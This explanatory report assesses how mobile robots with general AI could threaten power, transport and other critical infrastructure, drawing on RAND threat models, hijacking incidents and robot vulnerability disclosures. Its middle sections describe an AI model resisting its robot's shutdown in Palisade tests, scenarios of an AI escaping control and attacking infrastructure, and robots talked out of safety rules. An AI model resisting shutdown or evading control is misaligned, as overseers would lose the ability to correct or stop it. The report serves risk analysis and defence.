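# Critical infrastructure vulnerabilities that mobile robots with general AI could exploit

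## Critical infrastructure, mobile robots and general AI

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a society's safety, health or economy, such as power, transport and water. Most of these systems date from a time when physical sabotage required a person to enter the site and escape afterwards, and fences, guards and the threat of prison can deter or stop a person. Mobile robots are machines that sense their surroundings and move through them, including drones, driverless vehicles, warehouse robots, robot dogs and human-shaped robots. Until recently, nearly all of them did one job. General AI, meaning AI that can plan and carry out many kinds of task it wasn't specially built for, could change that, and the US research organisation RAND has warned about putting it into robots. The effect on power grids, transport and logistics would depend partly on what the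 robots can do and partly on how easily each service breaks and how quickly it can be repaired.

### Which systems count as critical

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the directive on the resilience of critical entities, defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system that an essential service needs. An essential service is one "crucial for the maintenance of vital societal functions", the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive names eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production, processing and distribution of food. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to decide which companies and public bodies in those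 sectors count as critical.

A 2001 US statute, still in force, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how federal agencies apply that definition across sixteen sectors. The State of Maine lists them as energy, nuclear reactors and their waste, dams, water and wastewater, transport, food and farming, communications, information technology, finance, health, emergency services, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defence industry, government buildings and commercial premises. The European list has a separate sector for space but none for dams, chemicals or emergency services. Both lists include power, transport, water, communications, health, food and finance.

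Neither list shows where the danger is, because a sector contains thousands of sites and most matter little. The US government's national database of assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and according to the Congressional Research Service they ranged from nuclear power plants to petting zoos. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations individually. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier, but some of its intended users in government and industry told auditors it was of little use. Policy has since shifted somewhat from protecting particular assets to keeping functions going, on the reasoning that a well-designed system makes any one of its parts less critical.

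### What lets a robot act in the world

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on robots in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) say that robots first need to be able to navigate safely and manipulate objects, for instance by turning a valve or picking something up. Both are hard for machines, though easy for people. To navigate an unfamiliar place, a robot usually has to draw a map and work out its own position on it at the same time, by matching what its cameras and laser scanners detect with landmarks it recorded earlier. One bad match can make both the map and the estimated position wrong. Manipulation adds the difficulty that objects can slip, bend or stick when the robot touches them.

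The third ability is onboard computing. A machine that carries enough computing power can keep acting when its radio link drops, while one that relies on a distant data centre must stop or fall back on simple routines. The fourth is general AI, which determines how many different jobs the machine can use the other three abilities for.

Real machines have these abilities in very uneven measure. A robot vacuum maps a flat on a small, cheap computer, but stairs defeat most models and few can pick anything up except dirt. A delivery drone crosses rivers, fences and traffic without trouble and can then do little except let go of a parcel. A driverless car carries far more computing than either, enough to get through a busy junction with nobody at the wheel, and it moves a tonne or two at road speed. It has no arms, though, and its AI only drives. A humanoid is slow, and it can fall over. It does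 have hands, it fits through doors, and it can in principle use the tools and controls that people use, which is the main argument for building a robot in that shape at all. It is also one of the machines into which makers are trying hardest to put general AI. (The US import restrictions of July 2026 make no such distinctions: as IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) points out, they cover the vacuum and the humanoid alike.)

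Makers hope to supply the fourth ability with a robotics foundation model, a large AI model trained on images, language and robot movements that turns instructions into physical actions. Suppose a worker tells a robot to put a box on the second shelf. The model converts the sentence, the latest camera pictures and the current position of the robot's joints into a common numerical form. It then produces a short run of movements, often lasting no more than a second or so, that sets how far each joint should turn and when the gripper should close. Ordinary motor controllers carry out the run, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the box is on the shelf. The model has learned from many recordings of similar actions, so nobody has to write a program for boxes or shelves. Engineers call this design a vision-language-action model. It is weak at long tasks because small errors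 add up and it models physical cause and effect poorly. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), makers are addressing this by adding a world model, a component that predicts how the scene will change, so that the robot can take later steps into account when choosing its movements.

### How many robots there are

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint figures that the Chinese technology site ITHome reported on 4 December in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

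Other counts of humanoid robots differ, sometimes widely. For 2025, the research firm Omdia put the total at a little over 13,000 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*), Counterpoint Research at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), and the research firm IDC at about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted only about 7,000 because it included only machines taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial or professional work outside research and entertainment (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The gap widens in 2026. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids worldwide and the firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as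 Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). A Chinese industry body put the total from China alone at more than 40,000 for the same six months, according to World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026).

Much of the disagreement is about whether robots on wheels count as humanoids. The Chinese maker Agibot sells both walking robots and robots with a human-like torso on a wheeled base. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes how its rival Unitree has complained for months that the wheeled ones should not count. Unitree has an obvious interest, since it would rank first if only two-legged robots counted. Totals also depend on whether they count robots ordered, built or delivered. Unitree (2026) stated that in 2025 it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids and built more than 6,500, with orders higher than deliveries. The Chinese industry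 body's figure is still hard to reconcile with the others, and it may be based on a much looser definition of a humanoid. The safe reading is that tens of thousands of humanoids have shipped in 2026 and that the number has roughly tripled in a year.

Humanoids are few compared with most other kinds of robot. The International Federation of Robotics recorded sales of 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, most of them household machines, and 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics, the group that includes warehouse robots. Both figures cover only a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. The US aviation regulator has hundreds of thousands of drones on its register. Driverless cars are rarer than humanoids, but they operate in public traffic and most humanoids do not. Waymo,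 the largest US operator of driverless taxis, had a fleet in the low thousands at the end of 2025. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts another 5 million robots in factories, but these are mainly arms bolted to the floor and fall outside the definition of a mobile robot.

The number of separate machines can also mislead because robots rarely operate alone. A fleet is many robots that share software, an operator or a cloud service. Fleets bring the risk of common-cause failure, in which one flaw or command makes many machines fail or misbehave at the same time. Market concentration and the growth of renting both increase this risk. ITHome reported that five makers accounted for 85% of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The International Federation of Robotics found that renting is already the main business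 model for professional service robots in the United States, and Counterpoint Research expects dedicated platforms to manage leased humanoids. Shared platforms make maintenance cheaper, but they also let a single login give access to more machines.

### What humanoids do now and what holds them back

Humanoid robots are mostly used to perform or to produce data. Entertainment accounted for 33.6% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web. Data production and research accounted for 27%, guiding people in public places 19%, manufacturing 12.8% and logistics 4.9%. The share for data production and research is large because robotics foundation models need recordings of movement, and using robots is one way to make them. IDC (2026) likewise found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection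 and guided tours.

Smart Analytics Global gives a higher figure, putting industrial and commercial uses above 70% of shipments in the same half-year. "Commercial" probably includes shop guides and hired dancers that Counterpoint puts in other categories, so the 70% is weak evidence of robots doing industrial work. Fleet sizes also suggest that industrial use is limited. One group of Chinese theme parks expects to have about 1,000 Agibot machines by the end of 2026, while carmakers that test humanoids typically use fewer than ten, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026). Counterpoint still classed factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept in the third quarter and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

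Humanoid robots are limited partly by battery life. Unitree gives about two hours per charge for its G1, the most widely shipped humanoid, though UBTech has shown a factory model that changes its own battery. Dexterity and reliability are harder to fix. Smart Analytics Global lists both as unsolved problems, along with training data, safety and cost. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chan that humanoids are expensive to produce, fragile in use and dependent on highly structured surroundings. The International Federation of Robotics says many current uses still need teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine from a distance.

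These limits matter for steady, profitable work, but less for a machine that only has to do one thing once. A robot that drops one box in twenty would perform poorly in a warehouse, but that failure rate would not rule out harm, and a teleoperated robot can do damage without any general AI. The limits also may not last. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global forecasts shipments of 500,000 humanoids, IDC more than 510,000 and Bank of America 1.2 million. Forecasts in this industry clearly tend to be optimistic, but even the lowest of the three is nearly ten times what Counterpoint expects for 2026.

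### The five exposure tests

Five questions allow comparison between sectors as different as railways and fuel storage. They concern access, concentration, restoration time, fallback and spread. The last four closely resemble criteria that the European Union's directive tells governments to use when judging the seriousness of a disruption, including market share, duration, the availability of alternatives and the dependence of other sectors. Access has no counterpart among these criteria because they measure the effects of a loss, whatever its cause. Robots matter mainly because they change what could cause a loss. The answers to the five questions cannot simply be added together, because a site that any drone can reach may be of little concern if crews can repair it the same day, while a part that takes a year to replace is a concern even if it is well protected.

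A machine has **access** if it can reach the equipment or already works there. Whether it can reach the equipment depends on distance, terrain and barriers, which affect flying and rolling machines differently. A robot that already works there has insider access, meaning it is allowed in a place that outsiders cannot enter. Robots with insider access are already common. Sharma and Pursiainen survey the eleven European sectors and find robots inspecting transmission towers, pipelines, offshore wind farms and undersea equipment, crawling through water and sewage systems, and carrying supplies in hospitals. They find little beyond security patrols in banking, finance and public administration. Their survey describes kinds of use but gives no numbers, so it does not show how much of any sector has robots inside. Humanoids are starting to follow. Morgan Stanley told Chan that many of the Chinese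 orders for humanoids in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, for places that included power plants and data centres.

**Concentration** is the degree to which a service depends on one place. The extreme case is a single point of failure, a site or part whose loss stops the service because nothing can take over from it. Such points are hard to find. The Congressional Research Service notes that Allied planners in the Second World War struggled to identify the critical parts of the enemy's industry, and that bombing raids that hit their targets often achieved less than planned because the wider war economy adapted. A saboteur with robots would face the same difficulty, but an accident could strike a critical part by chance.

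**Restoration time** is the time from the loss of a service to its return. It can be much shorter than the repair if operators find a way round the damage. It depends on spare parts, skilled crews and whether those crews can safely enter the site. Many small faults at once can therefore take longer to clear than a single large one if they all need the same crews.

A **fallback** is a way for people to keep a service going without the failed part, such as manual operation or backup power. Most fallbacks are temporary because generators need fuel and staff need sleep, so it is useful to compare how long a fallback lasts with how long restoration takes. Automation can weaken a fallback without anyone deciding to remove it, because manual operation needs people nearby who still know how to do the job.

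In a cascade, one failure overloads other parts or cuts off their supplies, causing them to fail too. The European Union's directive covers so many sectors under one law partly because a disruption that begins in one company can spread well beyond it. Sharma and Pursiainen identify electricity and digital networks as the sectors where failures most often escalate. Robots depend on both, for charging and for instructions, so a power cut or network failure can also stop the machines that inspect and supply other services.

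## What robots with general AI would add to existing threats

A person can already damage a power line or a railway track. RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that robots with general AI would add a new threat, an attacker who could act in thousands of places at once through machines that people there had bought and let in. The paper discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. This is a more demanding standard than general AI, but most of the paper's argument applies to both.

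### The argument premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots are spreading through homes, streets and workplaces.
2. Outsiders can hack them.
3. General AI could direct many of them at once.
4. So one update or one hack could turn a large number of robots into hostile insiders.

The spread of robots is the easiest part to accept. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Vermeer and colleagues add that robots worldwide far outnumber the whole US federal workforce, including soldiers, so they would also outnumber the officials responsible for overseeing them. This argument is weak because regulators mostly deal with designs and companies, not individual machines, and a count that includes small drones is a poor measure of possible harm.

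There is also good evidence that outsiders can hack robots. Anyone who controls a robot's software can control its motors. Vermeer and colleagues think an attacker might not have to change the software, because a robot that follows instructions could follow malicious ones. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target login credentials, cloud services and update channels, which many robots can share. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported that researchers also keep finding flaws in the robots themselves, some of them still unfixed. Not every fleet would be easy to take over, and Vermeer and colleagues think existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly.

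The added threat depends mostly on general AI. An attacker who gained control of 1,000 robots today, in 1,000 different rooms and streets, could either steer a few at a time or send them all the same crude command, such as to stop. With general AI, each robot could work out for itself how to serve a common goal wherever it was. Vermeer and colleagues cite a projection by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that artificial general intelligence could arrive before 2030, and surveys in which AI researchers thought it might take longer, but they don't commit to a date. AI could also help attackers break in. It is already finding security weaknesses. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that in December 2026 AI laboratories disclosed new ones in encryption.

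Vermeer and colleagues go further than their premises allow when they write that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". One update normally reaches only one maker's machines, or those on one cloud service, and it can't give a robot hands or a faster processor. The machines that worry them most combine mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run general AI, and hardly any robot on sale clearly has all three. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that one update or hack could turn one maker's fleet into insiders, able to do whatever harm their hardware allows. That would still be serious, because robots with insider access are already past the fences and guards. One maker's fleet can also be a large share of all the robots of its kind, since a few makers dominate the humanoid market.

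### Who could do how much harm

Vermeer and colleagues sort the threats by who is behind them and how bad they could get:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General warfare that combines people, AI and robots |
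| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign with AI and robots | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Lone or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

The table is based on reasoning about what could happen, not on past events, and it gives no probabilities. Most of its cells concern violence against people. Infrastructure appears mainly at the severe end, where Vermeer and colleagues imagine a state, or an AI that has escaped human control, co-ordinating attacks on many facilities. Their most detailed example is the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They also expect recovery to be slow if robots have taken over much of the repair work by then, because too few trained people might be left to do it.

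They leave out robots that a hostile state builds for itself and sends to war. "General warfare" in the table must therefore mean a war that the attacker wages partly through robots already inside the other country. The exclusion makes sense for critical infrastructure, because armed forces are responsible for stopping an enemy's drones at the border, while a compromised delivery robot is first a problem for the company that let it in. Given this exclusion, even highly destructive wartime drone attacks are poor evidence for the argument.

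### Five routes to harm

The table covers people who turn robots against others, but robots could also do harm without any human attacker. The right response depends on the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025, with current and former officials and analysts playing the US president's security advisers. In the fictional scenario, an attack through driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. If it was China, players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was an AI out of control, they wanted to co-operate rapidly with China to lock down networks, but the United States could hardly do both. In the game, players learned a week later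 that it was the AI. The exercise is useful evidence of how officials might react, though it can't show how likely such an attack is.

Hijacking means taking control of someone else's robot. In May 2024, hackers did this to at least three Ecovacs robot vacuums in three US states. They shouted racial slurs at owners through the speakers and used a robot to chase a dog around a Los Angeles home, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. One robot kept going until somebody unplugged it. Nobody has established how many robots the hackers reached in total.

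A much larger, unintentional case came to light in February 2026. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a games controller, and found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could watch live video from strangers' homes, switch on the microphones and draw up floor plans. He reported the fault instead of exploiting it, and DJI has since fixed it, according to *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (Semafor, 2026). One hobbyist with an AI coding assistant had reached more machines than most people would expect of an individual, which makes the empty cell in the bottom row of the table less reassuring. Hijacked vacuums can do very little, though. A hijacked robot that wrecks part of a power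 station or a port is still a projection, which Vermeer and colleagues support with imagined examples.

An owner who misuses a robot already has access to it, so the main technical obstacle is whatever the robot's AI refuses to do. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI in physical machines, cites research in which people could talk robots on the market out of their safety rules, as they can with chatbots. An owner could then order harmful acts such as deliberate collisions. These tests are good evidence that refusals offer weak protection, but much weaker evidence that a robot could complete a difficult attack on infrastructure, which would take far more than a willingness to obey. Armed forces already use AI-controlled drones that can kill, but according to *Embodied AI*, fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat in 2025. RAND's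 argument also doesn't cover a state's own military machines.

A supplier could take control of its customers' robots through the updates it writes, without finding a flaw or stealing a password. Vermeer and colleagues worry about China in particular, and TechRepublic reported that Chinese makers accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. The evidence so far shows robots sending out data, not sabotage. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) describes an audit in which a Unitree humanoid sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Sabotage would ruin a supplier's foreign business once discovered, so it seems more plausible in a war or grave crisis than in peacetime. An outsider who hacked the supplier would have less to lose and would gain the same control over every customer's robots.

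An AI might also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, or pursue its intended goal in a way that nobody wanted. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which an AI model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. When the model saw a person press the dog's shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer, but in simulated trials they didn't eliminate it.

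Researchers disagree about why AI models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines an earlier, software-only Palisade experiment and traces the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the instructions clearly put shutdown first. That explanation may not fully apply to the robot dog, where clear instructions helped but didn't always work. For someone standing next to a moving robot, whether the shutdown button works matters more than why the robot resists. RAND's scenario, in which AI agents spread worldwide and take control of factories, goes far beyond the experiment with one robot dog in a room and remains speculative.

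Robots can also cause harm by accident, and this is the threat with the most everyday evidence. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. More robots or a faster pace of work could also explain such a rise, so it doesn't prove that the AI was at fault. A robot may cause an accident because it misunderstands its goal or breaks down mechanically. It may also have learned in a simulation that differs from the real world, or lack common sense, like a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

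Nobody has yet recorded a robot accident that brought down a whole essential service. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. He draws on *Normal Accidents*, in which Charles Perrow argues that some systems will have accidents however good their safety devices are, because they are so complex that nobody can foresee how small failures will combine, and so tightly coupled that there is little time or spare capacity to catch an error. Perrow was writing about infrastructure and advanced technology long before AI agents arrived. Jackson argues that agents add fast, unpredictable behaviour to the same systems, and points out that agents have already wiped companies' code and disrupted online services. He compares AI accidents to fires, some of which start small and spread while others are big from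 the start.

### Common-cause failure in numbers

Common-cause failure can make a fleet's accidents big from the start, and a calculation shows how easily an average can hide the danger.

Suppose an essential service depends on 2,000 robots, each with a 1/1,000 chance of failing on any given day. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so one robot's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. On average, two robots fail each day (2,000 × 1/1,000). Between zero and four fail on about 95% of days, and ten or more fail in a day about once in 60 years.

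Now suppose the robots fail only together. All of them install the same update every day, and each update has a 1/1,000 chance of stopping the whole fleet for that day. The average is still 2,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 failures a day, but the standard deviation is now 2,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 63. On average, nothing fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 2,000 robots stop on the remaining day, which comes about every 2.7 years. The chance of at least one such day in any given year is 31%.

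An operator would have to plan for these two fleets differently. If failures are independent and staff fix each robot by the next day, nine spares are enough except on about one day in 60 years. Spares don't help with the faulty update if they run the same software. If a technician needs 15 minutes to restart a robot by hand, independent failures create about half an hour of work a day, while the faulty update creates 500 hours of work while the service is down.

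The fleet with the shared flaw also looks safer until the flaw is triggered. In a typical year the independent fleet has about 730 failures, while the other has a 69% chance of having none. A manager who compared one year's records would probably make the mistake of choosing the fleet with the shared flaw.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of robots, *p* each robot's daily chance of failing, and *ρ* the correlation between the failures of any two robots, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation of the daily total is then

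√( *n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*] ).

This gives 1.4 when *ρ* = 0 and 63 when *ρ* = 1. A correlation of only 0.01 gives about 6.5, because a fleet of 2,000 machines has nearly two million pairs, and the small correlations between them add up.

The calculation assumes that the bad day comes by chance, but an attacker could choose a day when the service was least able to cope. It also assumes that the robots only stop. Robots that kept moving under the wrong instructions could do damage of their own, which is the case RAND has in mind. The DJI fault came closest in scale, since a single error gave access to thousands of robots at once, but those robots were weak. Palisade's robot dog was more capable and had a more general AI controlling it, but it was only one robot. RAND's argument depends on large numbers, capable bodies and general AI in the same fleet, and no known incident has combined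 all three.

### Four objections

Saboteurs with ordinary tools and people who pilot drones can already attack infrastructure, and robots would probably add very little to a single attack on a single place. A person is more adaptable than any robot on sale and far better with their hands. Vermeer and colleagues argue that attackers who use robots would run a lower risk of injury or identification, but piloted drones already offer much of that protection. Robots could add more to simultaneous attacks on many places. A human group needs a recruit or a pilot for nearly every place it wants to attack at the same moment, and every extra person may back out, make a mistake or talk to the police. A group that controlled a fleet of robots through one flaw wouldn't need those people, provided that general AI could direct the machines. That premise is the least tested of the three, so robots probably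 add little to existing threats today, but they will add more if AI gets better at controlling them.

People who doubt that AI needs bodies at all are harder to answer. An AI that could shut down a pumping station over a network would not need a robot on site. Smith and colleagues themselves expect an out-of-control AI to act through computer networks, at least at first, and robots are only one target in their scenario, alongside the control systems of water and power supplies. Serious AI attacks on infrastructure will probably come through networks before they come through robots.

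Robots could make a network attack worse because they can reach equipment that has no network connection and cause damage that outlasts the attack. After a purely digital attack, staff can often switch to manual operation and restore the software from a clean copy, but a broken part has to be replaced by a crew that can safely reach it. Players in RAND's exercise wanted manual backups and shutdown switches for machines, and they doubted that the government could quickly shut down the dangerous machines without shutting down all of them. Hostile or erratic robots could also prevent manual operation by keeping staff off the site, so they are a greater threat in combination with a network attack than on their own.

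The limits of today's robots seem to rule out a humanoid uprising in the next year or so. Lichtenberg reports that Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, called Elon Musk's vision of a future run on humanoids "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks believes that today's humanoids will never learn to be dexterous, however many billions investors spend on training them. The International Federation of Robotics is less categorical, but it also finds that humanoids lack a strong business case, especially in industry.

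Doubts about robots' dexterity apply much less to driverless vehicles and drones, which can do harm without hands. Humanoids are also improving. Perlo and colleagues note that by 2025 robots had finished half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior information. Updates can make a robot more capable after purchase, within the limits of its hardware, so an operator can't judge its future risk only by what it does on delivery. Lichtenberg adds that Brooks's doubts may not apply to a humanoid that a person or an AI agent controls remotely. Clumsiness also makes a robot more likely to cause accidents.

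The last objection is that robots also protect infrastructure. They already patrol sites, inspect equipment and go to places too dangerous for people, and they could shorten repairs. Their role as guards is still small. The International Federation of Robotics counted 3,100 robots sold for search, rescue and security in 2024, 19% more than the year before (*Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern*). About three-quarters of these were security robots, which made up only about 1% of all professional service robots sold that year. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. The objection is therefore a good argument against keeping robots out of infrastructure altogether.

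Relying on robots to guard and repair infrastructure adds risks of its own. A guard robot needs access to almost all of a site, so a hijacker would gain more from it than from a machine that stays in one room. If the guard and repair robots share software with the machines they are meant to back up, one flaw can disable both the service and its protection. Robots save a little labour every day, whereas a shared flaw can cause no harm for years and then a great deal at once. Jackson recommends judging AI by its net benefit, meaning what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. For a fleet, that calculation has to include the rare day when every robot stops. If the operator has let its human crews go by then, the losses may exceed several years of savings.

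## How robots can come under someone else's control

An instruction to a robot usually passes through several computers before the robot moves, and an intruder who controls one of them may be able to control the robot. Suppose a warehouse manager uses a phone app to send a robot to the loading bay. The app contacts the maker's cloud service, which checks that the manager's account owns the robot and forwards the order over a wireless link. An AI model, on the robot or in the cloud, plans how to carry out the order, and the robot's own computer drives the motors. The maker also occasionally sends an update that replaces some of this software.

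| Layer | What it does | How far one fault can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own computer | Runs the motors, cameras and stop functions | One robot at a time, though every copy of the model may have the same flaw |
| Wireless links | Carry orders to the robot and video back | Robots within radio range |
| The maker's cloud service | Checks who owns each robot, stores maps, forwards orders | Every robot that uses the service |
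| Software updates | Change robots that customers already own | Every robot that installs the update |
| The AI model | Turns instructions and camera images into actions | Every robot that runs the model |

A flaw in the robot's own computer may exist in 10,000 machines, but an intruder still has to reach each one. Through a cloud service, an intruder can reach all the robots at once, because they already connect to it and take commands from it. Updates and AI models can also affect the whole fleet, since the maker prepares them once and copies them to every robot. A fault in any of these shared layers can therefore lead to common-cause failure, in which many robots fail for the same reason.

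The degree of control also varies. An intruder may only be able to watch through the cameras, or may also be able to stop the robot, steer it, or lock out the rightful operator. The difference between watching and steering is large for infrastructure, though news reports often call all these kinds of access "hacking a robot".

### Flaws in robots on sale

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who discovered that the Unitree G1 humanoid sends status reports to outside servers, audited one in 2025 and found serious mistakes in its elaborate protection. They also ran an AI security agent on the robot, and the agent prepared an attack on Unitree's own servers. An intruder could therefore use a hijacked humanoid as a computer inside the building, regardless of what it could do with its hands.

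*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), published by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, covered a flaw that could have spread across many of Unitree's robots. Unitree said on 29 September that it had finished most of the fixes. Mayoral-Vilches told the society that "Robots are only safe if secure", and the society stressed that the researchers' aim was to get manufacturers to take security seriously, not to exaggerate the danger.

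A year later the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found new flaws in the G1 EDU, a separate version of the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of the computer that runs its movement, cameras and speakers. Unitree's cloud service was partly at fault because it did not check whether a request for information about a robot came from its owner's account. Unitree added that check in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings on 27 August.

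A fix for the robot's own software took longer. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released a new version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not tested it. He had also shown that one hijacked G1 could pass the attack on to another. This is the most worrying part of his work, because the attack could reach many robots without going through a shared service each time. But he tried it only with two robots in one room, and The Hacker News reported that the July fix breaks that demonstration. Nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws.

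*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes three flaws in a rugged robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE rated their severity between 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10. Between them, the flaws could let a nearby intruder watch through the cameras, steer the robot, trigger its emergency stop, join a session without the operator noticing, or shut the operator out and keep them out. INCIBE listed no solution and no known attacks.

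The agency had already registered another flaw in the Vision 60 in October 2025, with a severity score of 9.2. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41108* recorded no patch and no known attacks at the time. An intruder must be close to each robot to exploit the 2026 flaws, so they are poorly suited to taking over a fleet. They still matter because the Vision 60 works at guarded sites, where a nearby intruder could take control of a machine that the guards are used to seeing walk around inside.

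The best evidence of how many robots one flaw can expose comes from household vacuums. A researcher known as tokay0 found that Shark's cloud service gave each robot vacuum far more authority than it needed, allowing it to send commands to others in the same region. He bought two vacuums and used one to take remote control of the other. On some models, he could also have obtained live video, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He then monitored one cloud region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of which belonged to devices that sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature.

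That is almost 100 times the number of vacuums in the DJI case, but the DJI hobbyist had access to his, while tokay0 only saw signs that the Shark vacuums might respond and never tried to command them. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw. Even so, the flaw shows how a small mistake about permissions in a shared service could expose far more robots than any intruder could reach in person.

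### Shared layers can also speed up repairs

SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw on its servers by 20 July 2026, without owners having to do anything. Unitree's new ownership check took effect the same way. Both makers could protect thousands of robots at once because they worked through the same cloud services that an intruder could have used to control them.

Fixes to a robot's own software take longer because somebody has to install them. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots' factory arms, which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The company released a patch, but every factory that has not installed it still has the flaw. The arms are not mobile, but owners of mobile robots face the same problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw. The vulnerability database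 GCVE lists software fixes for Ecovacs lawnmowers and vacuums that, in some cases, a nearby intruder could take over completely. Criminals are known to have hijacked Ecovacs robots in 2024, but not those of any other maker named here.

An operator who learns of a flaw before a fix exists must choose between running robots that a stranger might control and switching them off. In *Hacking Embodied AI*, Recorded Future advises customers to plan how they would keep operating if they had to take a whole fleet offline. The company sells security services, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the advice is sound. For a service that depends on its robots, switching them off as a precaution causes the same interruption as an attack that stops them.

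### What counts of flaws can and cannot measure

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped to build it, and according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, VicOne researchers also run the group.

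In the group's first analysis, which ran to 16 November, 897 of the 1,134 assessed records (79%) were for flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably require the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software. Fences and locked doors therefore offer little protection against most of these flaws, although a locked door can still keep an intruder out of Bluetooth range.

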